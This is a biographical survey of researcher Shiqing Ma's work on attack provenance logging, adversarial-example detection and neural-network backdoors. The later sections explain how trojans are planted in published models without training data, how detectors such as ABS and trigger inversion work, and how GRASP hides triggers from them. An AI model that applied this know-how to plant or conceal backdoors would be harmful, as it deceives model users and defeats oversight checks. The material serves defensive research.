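# Shiqing Ma: education and research career at Purdue, Rutgers and UMass Amherst

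## Education, university posts and awards

Shiqing Ma is a computer scientist who works on computer security, machine learning and software engineering. He teaches at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he is an associate professor in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences. According to his current UMass Amherst profile (*Shiqing Ma*), he builds computing systems with machine-learning components and applies program analysis and verification so that people can check both the system and its algorithms for security. Program analysis means working out what software does by reading its code or watching it run, and verification means proving that software has a stated property. Ma also belongs to the university's AI Security Lab, AI Safety Initiative and Cybersecurity Institute.

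Two subjects recur in his publications. One is investigating attacks on computers to find out how the attacker got in and what they accessed or changed. The other is the security of neural networks, the trained models behind most modern AI, particularly hidden behaviour that someone has planted in them.

### Degrees and posts

Ma earned a bachelor's degree in engineering from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2013. In October of that year, he was fifth of seven authors on a paper, led by Yaozu Dong, about keeping an online service running by using virtual machines in lockstep. By March 2014 he was working on security. According to his UMass Amherst publication list, he was first author of a symposium paper, with Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu, on using logs to detect intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. He completed his doctorate under Zhang at Purdue University in 2019.

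He was then an assistant professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey from September 2019 to June 2023, according to an older UMass Amherst profile, *Shiqing Ma*. Rutgers' *Faculty Details* lists him in four research groups: computer security, cryptography and privacy, programming languages and compilers, and software engineering. None is an AI group, although he had been publishing on neural networks since 2018.

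Ma moved to UMass Amherst in 2023. The university's trustees awarded him tenure on 11 June 2025, less than six years after he started his first faculty job. The university announced 42 new tenure awards, seven of them in computer science. An older profile still lists him as an assistant professor, but the tenure list and his current profile supersede it.

### Provenance, audit logs, adversarial examples and backdoors

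**Provenance** is a record of where data or an event in a computer system came from and what it affected. In a food recall, a supermarket uses similar records to trace contaminated lettuce back to the farm that supplied it, then forward to every other shop that stocked it. Someone investigating a computer break-in likewise looks for the root cause and the extent of the damage. The common technique, as Rutgers described it when announcing one of Ma's grants, is to record a system's past events and convert them into a causal graph, a diagram that links each event to the ones it depended on. Penn Provenance, a University of Pennsylvania project, addresses a similar problem in scientific data, where results such as gene sequences pass through many human and computational steps, often at several institutions.

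An **audit log** is an operating system's record of events, such as file reads and network connections. It gives the order of events but not the reasons for them. For example, it may show that a mail program saved a file, that a second program opened the file, and that the second program then contacted an unfamiliar address. Provenance analysis uses the log to establish whether the first event led to the last.

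An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose a phone uses a model to sort its owner's photographs by subject. Without changing the model, a stranger alters a few thousand pixels in a picture of a dog by amounts too small to notice, then sends it to the owner. The owner sees a dog, but the phone files the picture under cats.

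A **backdoor**, which many papers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the **trigger**. Suppose an office door opens by face recognition. While the company is collecting training photographs, an attacker adds pictures of various people wearing yellow-framed glasses, each labelled with the manager's name. The model learns to recognise the staff, but also to identify anyone in yellow-framed glasses as the manager. Tests on ordinary photographs show nothing odd, but months later anyone wearing such glasses can walk in.

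The method in this example is data poisoning, which means planting malicious inputs in training data. Purdue University's *BANDS Workshop at ICLR 2023* (2022), the announcement of a research workshop on backdoors, describes it as the usual way to create a backdoor. It threatens people who download publicly available trained models and companies that build models from their users' data. Defenders can look for triggers in the inputs, examine the model for a backdoor, or try to remove the backdoor. ICLR's summary of the workshop, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning*, adds that many defences work only against particular types of attack. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked on detecting and removing backdoors.

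Purdue's announcement distinguishes backdoors from adversarial attacks by the effort each attack takes. An adversarial attacker has to compute a new alteration for every input, whereas the owner of a backdoor applies one pattern, chosen in advance, to any input. This is a fine rule of thumb, but there are exceptions, such as the "universal" adversarial patches in one of Ma's 2022 papers, with Bao Gia Doan as first author, which are single patterns meant to work across many inputs. A safer test is whether the attacker tampered with the model to create the weakness, as with a backdoor, or exploited one left by ordinary training, as with an adversarial example.

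### Awards

Ma's publication list marks five papers that won or nearly won a prize. The table also includes his grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the only honour he received alone.

| Year | Honour | Work | Ma's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Distinguished Paper, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | ProTracer | First of three authors |
| 2017 | Distinguished Paper, USENIX Security Symposium | MPI | First of six authors |
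| 2019 | Top-ten finalist, CSAW Best Applied Security Paper | ProFuzzer | Third of seven authors |
| 2022 | Best Paper, workshop on adversarial robustness at the European Conference on Computer Vision | FLIP | Tenth of eleven authors |
| 2022 | Best Student Paper Recognition, International Conference on Tools with Artificial Intelligence | Adversarial training with "batch norm shaping" | Second of two authors |
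| 2023 | NSF CAREER award | Interpretable provenance analysis | Sole recipient |

Ma's two distinguished papers are the strongest evidence of his own standing as a researcher. He was first author of both while a doctoral student, and they appeared at NDSS and USENIX Security, which are among the leading conferences in computer security. Both papers are about provenance. ProTracer alternates between logging events and marking data, and MPI lets an investigator view one attack from several perspectives.

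FLIP defends against backdoors in federated learning, in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains on its own data and sends in only the resulting changes to the model, so a dishonest one can send changes that carry a backdoor. Kaiyuan Zhang, a doctoral student at Purdue, was the first of eleven authors, Ma was tenth, and Xiangyu Zhang was last. Security papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and the supervising professor last, so this order suggests that Ma contributed to a project that others led. A version of the paper appeared at the main ICLR conference the following year.

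The student prize went to a paper by Brian Zhang and Ma on adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand adversarial examples by training it on them. The goal was to do this without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. ProFuzzer, with Wei You as first author, is conventional software security work. It is a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many varied inputs to try to expose flaws.

### The CAREER grant

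Ma's NSF CAREER award, *Interpretable Provenance Analysis for Heterogeneous Systems at Scale*, is worth $530,737 over five years, from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2028. CAREER awards are the NSF's most prestigious grants for early-career faculty, intended for people who could serve as role models in both research and teaching.

The project proposes software that collects provenance from systems that combine different kinds of components, including AI. The software must handle the volume of events that large systems produce and give results that a human investigator can understand. Rutgers' summary presents this combination as novel, since recording events and turning them into causal graphs is already common practice.

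AI components make the job harder. In the office door example, an audit log could show that the face-recognition program read an image from the camera and then sent the command to unlock. It would not show an investigator what in the image led to the model's output, or which training photographs had shaped that response. The summary describes a plan to build a foundation for reasoning about the "opaqueness of modern complex systems", but does not set out a method. The plan also includes training students and working professionals in security analysis.

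Ma's CAREER award funds research on provenance in systems that contain AI, not on backdoors, although backdoors take up more of his publication list. The list has fourteen entries for 2023, the year the funding began. Six have backdoors or trojans in their titles, and two are on the grant's subject. AirTag automates the investigation of attacks from the text of logs, and the other paper is about storing provenance graphs with the help of machine learning.

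It is less clear which university now holds Ma's NSF grant. His post at Rutgers ended in June 2023 and the grant began on 1 July. The NSF makes its grants to institutions, and a professor who moves can ask for a transfer. That would be normal here, but neither Rutgers' announcement nor the two UMass profiles, which only list the award among his honours, confirm that it happened.

### Teaching and conference service

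At UMass Amherst, Ma first taught an undergraduate course, Introduction to Computer and Network Security, in autumn 2023, spring 2024 and autumn 2024. His UMass Amherst homepage lists one later course, System for Deep Learning, a graduate class in spring 2026. The homepage does not cover his years at Rutgers.

His UMass profiles list service on editorial boards and on programme committees, which review conference papers, but do not name any. Purdue's announcement of the 2023 backdoor workshop, held online on 5 May, does not confirm that Ma had a role in it. The announcement names three of his co-authors as organisers, Xiangyu Zhang and the doctoral students Guanhong Tao and Kaiyuan Zhang, and mentions other organisers at other institutions without naming them.

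The call for papers for the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), scheduled for 15 to 19 November in The Hague, names Ma as one of three chairs of the track on the security and privacy of machine learning. The other two are Lea Schönherr of the German research centre CISPA and Fabio Pierazzi of University College London. The conference's *Program Committee* page lists the same three institutions for the track. The job is substantial because each track runs as a separate small conference with its own reviewers. The track's reviewers included Xiangyu Zhang and several of Ma's other co-authors from the Purdue group.

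The call required authors in this track to provide a threat model covering who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, how well the attack transfers to other models, and whether it is practical. It excluded collections of trial-and-error attacks and work on general model properties, such as resistance to natural noise, that has no clear bearing on security. These were the conference's rules, and the call does not attribute them to the track chairs.

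The call also split Ma's research areas between tracks. Papers on attacking or defending a model, including backdoor papers, belonged in his track, while papers that use machine learning to solve another security problem, as AirTag does with logs, belonged in the track for that problem. Chairs could not submit to their own track, so Ma could not have submitted a backdoor paper there that year, but he could still submit work on attack investigation to another track.

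## Doctoral research at Purdue: tracing attacks and detecting altered inputs

In his 2019 dissertation, *Effective and Efficient Computation System Provenance Tracking*, Ma brought together three systems he had built as a doctoral student. ProTracer records provenance in the operating system with low overhead. MPI adds information about what an application was doing at the time, such as which browser tab it was working on. NIC applies provenance to neural networks to detect adversarial examples. Ma was first author of all three papers, and Zhang was a co-author of each.

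### Working back from a stolen file

If a company discovers that someone has sent a confidential file to an outside address, its audit log should contain the records needed to trace the break-in and find the rest of the damage. But those records are mixed in with records of everything else the computer did. In *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking* (2018), Ma, Zhai and colleagues measured the logs of 20 virtual machines running ordinary server and desktop programs. Over 30 days, each machine produced between 60 GB and more than 1,100 GB of records. Searching logs of that size can take hours or days.

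**Dependence explosion** is a harder problem because it adds false links to the trail. The log does not show which inputs went into which output, so the usual tools assume that every output depends on all the program's earlier inputs, to avoid missing a real link. If a browser has been open all day and visited 200 sites, the last file it saved appears to depend on all 200. The false links multiply when another long-running program opens that file.

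**Taint tracking** means marking data from a given source and following the mark as the data moves through a system. Traditional versions follow it through every instruction the processor executes, which is precise but makes programs run several times slower. They also identify only the data's sources, not its history. The marks on a leaked document might show that it contains data from a certain website, but not which programs handled the data on the way.

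### ProTracer: logging only lasting changes

*ProTracer* (2016), by Ma, Zhang and Xu, combined logging with taint tracking. Its defence against dependence explosion came from BEEP, a 2013 system by Kyu Hyung Lee, Zhang and Dongyan Xu. Most long-running programs wait for a request or a mouse click, deal with it, and go back to waiting. BEEP treats each pass through this loop as a separate unit and assumes that an output depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit. A few dependences do cross between units, for example through a queue of pending downloads, and BEEP looks for these in advance.

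BEEP still logs every relevant event. ProTracer writes to the log only when a program does something with a lasting or outside effect, such as saving a file, sending data or starting another program. When a program reads a file or receives data, ProTracer adds a mark to the current unit in memory. Each log entry includes the marks added to its unit so far.

In their slides on the system, Ma, Zhang and Xu use the example of a browser that downloads a program called Taskman, which later sends out a file. Under ProTracer's rules, this happens:

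1. The browser receives data from a website. ProTracer marks the browser's current unit with the website and logs nothing.
2. The browser saves the data as a file, Taskman. ProTracer logs this, giving the website as a source.
3. The user runs Taskman. ProTracer logs the start of the new program and marks it with the Taskman file.
4. Taskman reads a confidential file. ProTracer adds a mark for that file and logs nothing, however many separate reads the program makes.
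5. Taskman sends data to an outside address. ProTracer logs this, giving the Taskman file and the confidential file as sources.

The investigator starts from the last entry, which identifies both the file at risk and the program that sent the data. The earlier entry for Taskman then leads to the website. This works because each file is marked with a single label, made up of the file and a time, that stands for everything the file depended on at that moment. Passing on one label takes fewer resources than copying a growing list of sources from program to program. Following the labels back also recovers the history that ordinary taint tracking loses.

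ProTracer also writes less to disk by first holding log entries in memory for a while. If a program creates a temporary file and deletes it before any other program has read it, ProTracer discards the entries for that file.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on five identical machines, emulating a day of computer use by five people with different habits. One ran web and file servers, one was revising for an exam, and another mostly watched films. They extended two of the emulations, a server and a busy desktop, to three months. They ran BEEP alongside ProTracer, then processed BEEP's output with LogGC, an earlier tool that removes redundant entries from finished logs.

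| Workload | BEEP | BEEP reduced by LogGC | ProTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five users, one day | 995 MB | 88 MB | 13 MB |
| Server, three months | 150.5 GB | 20.3 GB | 0.84 GB |
| Desktop, three months | 160.5 GB | 9.6 GB | 2.3 GB |

LogGC produced a smaller log for the person revising for an exam, 1.3 MB against ProTracer's 2.2 MB. Because LogGC works on finished logs, it can identify temporary files with certainty, whereas ProTracer sometimes has to write out a file's entries before the program deletes the file.

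ProTracer slowed server programs by less than 7% and desktop programs by less than 3.5%, whereas Linux's own audit system, on which BEEP depends, caused slowdowns of up to about 40%. But in a 2018 paper, Ma and colleagues reported that ProTracer constantly kept one processor about 95% busy, and that its low slowdown depended on reserving a processor for it. Their replacement, KCAL, discards redundant events inside the core of the operating system. It used 4% of a processor on average but slowed Firefox by about 15%.

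The ProTracer team also re-enacted five attacks, including a phishing email and a student who altered exam marks. ProTracer and BEEP identified the same sources, but ProTracer's causal graphs were smaller. In the phishing case, its graph had 305 nodes compared with BEEP's 864, and the search took 8 seconds compared with 64. ProTracer has two important limits. If a program has no loop that ProTracer can recognise, it treats the whole run as one unit, and dependence explosion can return. If an attacker takes over the core of the operating system, later log entries are unreliable.

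### MPI: dividing a program's run into meaningful units

A pass through a loop is a sensible unit for a web server, where it usually corresponds to one request, but in a browser it may correspond to one mouse movement. Ma, Zhai and colleagues found in *MPI* (2017) that five minutes of Firefox use, with 11 tabs and seven websites, produced a BEEP graph with thousands of nodes. BEEP and ProTracer also rely on training runs to discover the links between units. The team had not used Firefox's "Go back" button in its first training runs, so the trail broke at a page where the user had gone back.

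MPI, short for "Multiple Perspective attack Investigation", has programmers say what the units are. A browser with tabs must keep a record of each tab in memory, so a programmer can point to that record in the source code with a short annotation. There are four kinds:

- An **identifier** tells one unit from another, for example by a tab's number.
- An **indicator** is a variable that changes when the program may be switching between units.
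- A **channel** is a place where data passes from one unit to another, such as a text editor's internal clipboard.
- A **delegator** is a piece of work that one part of the program hands to another.

MPI then analyses the source code and inserts instructions wherever a switch could occur, so that the running program reports each switch to the logging system. Delegators are important in Firefox because its separate components for looking up web addresses, fetching pages and decoding images each work for several tabs at once. Every job carries the label of the tab that requested it, so an investigator can see all the work done for one tab together.

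Programmers can annotate several kinds of unit, so investigators can view the same events in more than one way. In the team's main example, a developer searches the web for a file-copying tool and downloads an infected one from a compromised forum, along with some video links. Dividing the run by tab shows how the developer got from the search results to the forum. Dividing it by website merges all the forum tabs into one node, making it obvious that the tool and the video links came from the same place.

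Ma and colleagues tested MPI on 20 programs. Firefox, with about eight million lines of code, needed 36 annotations, which MPI used to find 6,867 places to insert instructions. The text editor Vim needed eight annotations. A companion tool suggests which records to annotate, and it ranked the right one first in 42 of 52 cases. The annotations took the team anywhere from minutes to hours. Most programs ran less than 1% slower with MPI.

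The savings in storage varied widely between programs. Adding BEEP's units to the standard Linux log made Firefox's log 42% larger, while adding MPI's made it 18% larger. For Transmission, a file-sharing program that passes through its main loop every second, the increase was 18% with BEEP and 0.1% with MPI.

MPI found the correct root cause in all 13 attacks that the team took from earlier research. On average, it produced a quarter as many units as BEEP or ProTracer, but its graphs still had 92% as many nodes because most of these attacks followed simple paths. The reduction was far larger in another case, in which an administrator had accidentally exposed classified files on a server with thousands of connections. BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, while MPI's had 224 when divided by connection and 78 when divided by user, which is more useful for finding out who took which files.

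MPI's main drawback is that it needs someone who has the source code and is willing to annotate it. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) classes MPI as a manual method whose output investigators can analyse only after the event, so it can't be used to catch attacks in progress. Several of the researchers behind MPI worked on TRACE, though Ma did not. TRACE finds the relevant data structures automatically. It also had a tougher test, because an independent team attacked it in five exercises over four years, whereas the researchers who built ProTracer and MPI staged the attacks themselves. TRACE's records contained enough evidence to detect more than 80% of the attack stages. Ma returned to the annotation problem in *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which presents an automated version of MPI and lists him as second of seven authors.

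### NIC: checking activity inside a neural network

Ma was the first of seven authors on the paper LAMP (2017), his first step towards machine learning. LAMP traced the results of graph-based learning algorithms back to their input data by computing derivatives, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly.

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), his main paper on adversarial examples, borrows a different idea from software security, the invariant. An invariant is a condition that holds whenever a program runs normally, for example that only two particular lines of code ever call a certain function. If the condition fails, something has gone wrong. *NIC* looks for similar regularities inside neural networks.

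A neural network processes an input through layers of small units called neurons. Ma and his co-authors call a neuron active if its output is not zero. They found that attacks disturb this activity in two main ways, and NIC checks for both. Some attacks change which neurons in one layer activate which neurons in the next, a relation the team calls the layer's provenance. Others leave that pattern largely unchanged but produce unusual activation values.

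For the values, NIC learns what range and pattern of activation ordinary inputs produce in each layer. The provenance check is harder, because one of the tested models had a layer with 802,816 neurons, far too many for learning every combination across two layers. NIC therefore attaches a small classifier to each layer, which guesses the final answer from what the network has worked out so far. If the layers are the functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the classifier at layer *l* is

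D*ₗ* = softmax ∘ f*ₗ* ∘ … ∘ f₁

Here ∘ means applying the function on its right first, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. NIC then learns which pairs of guesses from neighbouring layers, D*ₗ*(x) and D*ₗ₊₁*(x), are normal for an ordinary input x. In a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs, the guess for a picture of a bird might change from bat to bird between an early layer and the next, since both animals have wings, but a change from dog to bird would be suspicious.

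NIC scores how well each new input fits the normal pattern at every layer and between every pair of neighbouring layers, then combines the scores into one decision. Because it learns only from ordinary inputs, it needs no examples of attacks and can, in principle, catch unfamiliar ones. It also leaves the original model unchanged.

"Provenance" has a looser meaning in NIC than in ProTracer. NIC can show that an image took an unusual route through the network, but finding out who altered the image or where it came from would still require an investigation.

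Ma and colleagues tested NIC against 11 attacks on 13 image-recognition models, generating 100 altered inputs per attack for each model. Seven of the attacks use the model's responses to calculate which pixels to change. The other four make visible changes: adjusting the brightness, covering part of the image with a rectangle, adding specks of dirt, or adding a trigger to activate a backdoor. The backdoor attack came from a 2018 paper on which Ma was second author.

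| Images | Altered inputs detected | Ordinary inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 2.5–3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 91–100% | 3.8–4.2% |
| ImageNet (larger, more varied photographs) | 89–100% | 7.2–15.9% |
| LFW (faces, backdoor attack only) | 100% | 2.4% |

The two checks complemented each other because small changes to many pixels mostly showed up as unusual values, while large changes to a few pixels and backdoor triggers showed up in the provenance check. Other detectors worked well against some attacks and poorly against others. On CIFAR-10, NIC caught all the inputs from one basic attack, while feature squeezing, which compares a model's answers to an image and to simplified copies of it, caught only about 20%.

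NIC's false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, at least for photographs like those in ImageNet. Even with the best of the ImageNet models, NIC would flag about 720 of every 10,000 ordinary images, so if real attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The detection rates in the table apply to an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about NIC. An attacker who also knows about NIC can look for an image that fools both, since NIC is itself a set of trained models. Ma and his co-authors acknowledge this and, as a partial defence, train several randomised versions of the detector and choose among them at runtime.

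They also designed an attack that assumes full knowledge of how NIC works. On MNIST, constructing adversarial examples this way took 1,200 times as long as with existing techniques and required changes 1.4 times as large on average. NIC therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The extra time would deter someone who needed thousands of altered images, but perhaps not someone who needed only one.

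"Attacks Meet Interpretability" (2018), with Guanhong Tao as first author and Ma as second of four, presents a related detector. It compares a network's answer with that of a modified version that gives more weight to features people can recognise. A difference between the two answers suggests that someone has altered the input. Nicholas Carlini, who co-invented three of the attacks used to test NIC, replied in 2019 that the detector fails against an attacker who knows about it.

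Carlini's reply shows that a high detection rate can mean little when the attacker is unaware of the detector, and NIC achieved the rates in the table under that condition. The reply was about the 2018 detector and does not show that NIC fails in the same way, but NIC's much more modest result against an informed attacker is a better guide to how much protection it offers.

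## Backdoors in neural networks: from the 2018 attack to the TrojAI report

One of the 11 attacks in the NIC tests used a backdoor planted by a method that Ma had helped develop the year before. Ma's joint work on backdoors with Zhang's group began with that method and continued after Ma left Purdue. Within two years, the group had shifted its focus to detecting backdoors.

### Planting a backdoor without the training data

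The attacker in the office door example slipped pictures into the company's training set. *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, studied a similar threat, in which a customer pays an outsider to train a model and the outsider plants a backdoor during training. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), considered an attacker who downloads a finished model that someone else has published, alters it and republishes it. This attacker can read and change everything inside the model but has none of its training data, which is realistic because people who share models often keep the data private.

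Simply retraining the model on images that carry a trigger works badly, because the network already responds strongly to the faces it was trained on. When the team tried this, the trigger worked on 99% of faces from a public collection but only 36% of faces from the original training data.

The attack that worked derives its trigger from the network and creates substitutes for the missing data. To make the trigger, the team picked a neuron that responds easily to changes in the input, then computed a small pattern that activates it very strongly. Retraining the network to link that neuron to the attacker's chosen answer is less disruptive than teaching it an arbitrary pattern. To replace the data, the team computed an image for each person the model can recognise, which the model confidently identifies as that person. Most of these images look nothing like the person, but retraining on them,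 with and without the trigger, largely preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

Liu and his co-authors attacked five models. The table shows the results for four of them. An attack counts as successful if the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present.

| Model's task | Trigger | Success on the model's original data | Success on outside data | Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs |
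|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Logo-shaped stamp | 95.5% | 100% | 2.6 points |
| Recognising spoken numbers | Background noise | 100% | 100% | 3.0 points |
| Estimating age from a face | Small stamp | 100% | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Judging the attitude of a sentence | Sequence of five words | 90.8% | 88.6% | 3.5 points |

The fifth model steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a billboard beside the road. The car drove normally until the billboard came into view, then turned right and left the track.

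These success rates depend on how visible the trigger is. In one series of face-recognition tests, an opaque trigger worked on 98.8% of the original images, but one that was 70% transparent worked on only 36.2%. Liu and colleagues' timings for altering the face-recognition model add up to more than three and a half days on a laptop, although they write that the attack can alter a very complex model within a day. The other four models took about seven hours or less.

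A backdoor can still cause errors after someone adapts the model to a new task. The team retrained the last layers of the altered age model to recognise gender instead. The adapted model scored 76.2% on ordinary photographs but 56.0% on photographs with the trigger, while a clean model adapted in the same way lost only about two points. The attacker could no longer choose the answer, because the old labels were gone, but could still make the model less accurate.

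Ma was the second of seven authors, and Zhang was the last. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) had released a version of the paper as a Purdue technical report. The project was mainly Yingqi Liu's, and Liu later wrote a Purdue dissertation on backdoors, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*.

The 2018 paper ends with a possible defence based on how a model's mistakes are distributed. A clean face-recognition model's mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the people it was trained to recognise, but the altered model's mistakes were concentrated on the person the attacker had chosen. To use this difference, a defender needs enough test images to produce a good number of mistakes.

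### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) describes a method intended to detect a backdoor using as few as one ordinary input for each label, or answer, that the model can give. The name stands for "Artificial Brain Stimulation", after the medical technique of applying a current to brain cells and observing the effect. Ma, by then at Rutgers, was the fourth of six authors.

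A trigger has to override everything else in the picture. The team reasoned that a backdoored network therefore probably contains a neuron that, at a certain level of activity, pushes the output towards the attacker's label whatever the input. ABS looks for such a neuron as follows:

1. It runs the model on an ordinary image and records the activity of every neuron.
2. It varies the activity of one neuron, holds the rest of that layer fixed, and tracks the score of each label.
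3. If the score of one label jumps far above the others, and the same jump appears with images of other labels, it marks the neuron as a suspect.
4. It searches for an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron to the level at which the jump occurred.
5. It stamps the pattern on other ordinary images. If they change to the same label, ABS reports a backdoor.

In the team's illustration, a neuron's activation is 20 when the model sees an ordinary picture of an aeroplane. Raising the activation to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which is enough to change the model's answer.

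The last two steps are necessary because a neuron in a clean model can also cause a jump if it represents a distinctive feature of some object. Such a neuron usually depends on many others, so no pattern can easily drive it to the required level on its own. ABS also ranks suspect neurons by the gap between the two labels they raise most, since an ordinary feature often raises several labels together.

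Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings and all of them in many. They also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

The ABS team mainly compared its method with Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an earlier detector that also reconstructs triggers. In the team's tests on small colour pictures, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image but none whose trigger covered more than 6%, whereas ABS does not depend on the trigger being small.

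ABS makes other assumptions that, according to the paper, may fail against more advanced attacks. It assumes that each target label has only one trigger, that the trigger works on nearly any input, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal it. An attacker could spread the backdoor over several neurons that take effect only in combination. ABS could in principle stimulate groups of neurons, but there would be vastly more groups to try than single neurons.

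### Trigger inversion as an optimisation

**Trigger inversion** means searching for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, in order to find out whether a model has one. Neural Cleanse does this directly, while ABS does it after finding a suspect neuron. For images, the standard approach is to choose a possible target label *t* and solve:

minimise over *m* and *p*:  Σ*ₓ* L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|,  where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

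Here *x* is an ordinary image and *p* is a pattern to place on it. The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original, and x′ is the stamped image. The model's output is f(x′), and the penalty L grows as that output moves away from the label *t*. The first term adds up this penalty over all the available images, so the search tends towards a pattern that works on all of them. The second term, |m|, is the total size of the mask, and a larger λ pushes the search towards a smaller mask.

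The search starts from a random mask and pattern, computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, and adjusts the mask and pattern to lower it. After many rounds, it has a candidate trigger for *t* and moves on to the next label. In the office door example, covering the area around the eyes would make the network identify anyone as the manager, whereas making it identify everyone as some other employee might require replacing most of the face. The unusually small mask for the manager's label would reveal the backdoor.

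The search can settle on the wrong pattern. The ABS team planted a backdoor that made a model label any picture with a yellow rectangle as an aeroplane. In 60% of runs, Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle, but in the other 40% it found a pattern that looked like a wing, a real feature of aeroplanes. ABS reduces this risk by using a particular neuron's activity to guide the search.

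### TrojAI: testing on withheld models

TrojAI began in 2020 and gave these methods a much harder test. Its test teams produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026). They released some for practice and withheld others. Each research team then submitted its detector as self-contained software, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on the withheld models without an internet connection. The researchers could not inspect those models by hand or adjust the detector while it ran.

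Ma belonged to one of the programme's four teams, listed under the company Peraton, and is the team's only listed member from the University of Massachusetts. The team also included Zhang and two colleagues from Purdue, as well as researchers from Indiana University. The final report presents its main account of trigger inversion under the joint name "Purdue-UMass performers" and does not separate out Ma's contribution.

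NIST scored detectors mainly by AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Reese and colleagues list these scores for trigger inversion under Purdue's name:

| Type of model | Rounds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 4 | 0.90–0.92 |
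| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 5 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

Nine of these 12 rounds also have trigger inversion scores from Indiana University, SRI International or both. Purdue had the highest score in six, tied in one and came second in two. The list includes only rounds in which trigger inversion performed acceptably, which Reese and colleagues count as more than half of the programme's rounds.

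They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is much faster, but it gives only a suspicion score, and the traces of a backdoor are harder to see in a large network. Trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself, which an investigator can then test.

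### Moving from pictures to words and objects

Reese and colleagues also found that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another. The general idea carries over, but the teams had to do substantial new work for each kind. The four Purdue-UMass methods below show why. In the papers on these methods, Ma is listed second to last, just before Zhang.

For images, the main problem was that searching every label separately is slow. K-Arm (2021) works on one label at a time but keeps switching between them. It favours labels whose candidate trigger is already small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it does not abandon the right label too early. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse and was slightly more accurate.

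Text needs a different kind of search because a word can't be changed in small steps, as a pixel's brightness can. PICCOLO (2022) represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, without trying to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO achieved an AUC of about 0.9 across 3,839 models and came first in two TrojAI rounds. DBS, from the same year, also starts with a blend of words but gradually forces it towards a single word.

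Object detectors are harder to scan because they examine many regions of an image at once, and a backdoor might affect any of them. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model in a round with a ten-minute limit. ODSCAN (2024) narrows the search to the most promising regions and finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

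The researchers who built the tools produced the figures in the last three paragraphs and wrote this part of the final report. NIST's results on withheld models are better evidence, but they may not carry over to new kinds of model either. Reese and colleagues warn that detectors easily become too closely fitted to the practice models or to the features of one round. Many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as how long the search runs, which suggests that teams worked hard to tune them for each test.

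Ma also contributed to GRASP (2024), a method for defeating trigger inversion, as the sixth of eight authors; Rui Zhu was first author. Trigger inversion searches depend on how a model's output changes near the trigger. An attacker who reshapes that response during training can hide the trigger from the search while keeping the backdoor effective. This is a serious limitation because a real attacker, unlike the TrojAI test team, could build a backdoor to evade the best-known detectors.

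### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, so that adding grass to another picture changes the model's answer. Researchers call this a **natural backdoor**, or natural trojan. Natural backdoors caused many false alarms in TrojAI, because finding a small, effective pattern doesn't prove that someone planted it.

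Ex-Ray (2022), with Liu as first author and Ma as fifth of six, tries to distinguish backdoors from natural differences between classes. Suppose that Anna and Beth, two people in a face-recognition system, differ mainly in their eyebrows. If changing Anna's eyebrows makes the model identify her as Beth, the change only exploits a real difference between them. If a sticker on Anna's cheek has the same effect, the model probably has a backdoor.

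Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping their activity between the two people's images also swaps the model's answers. It then finds the set that accounts for the effect of the suspected trigger. A large overlap between the sets suggests that the backdoor is natural, and a small one suggests that someone planted it. The Purdue-UMass researchers report that adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

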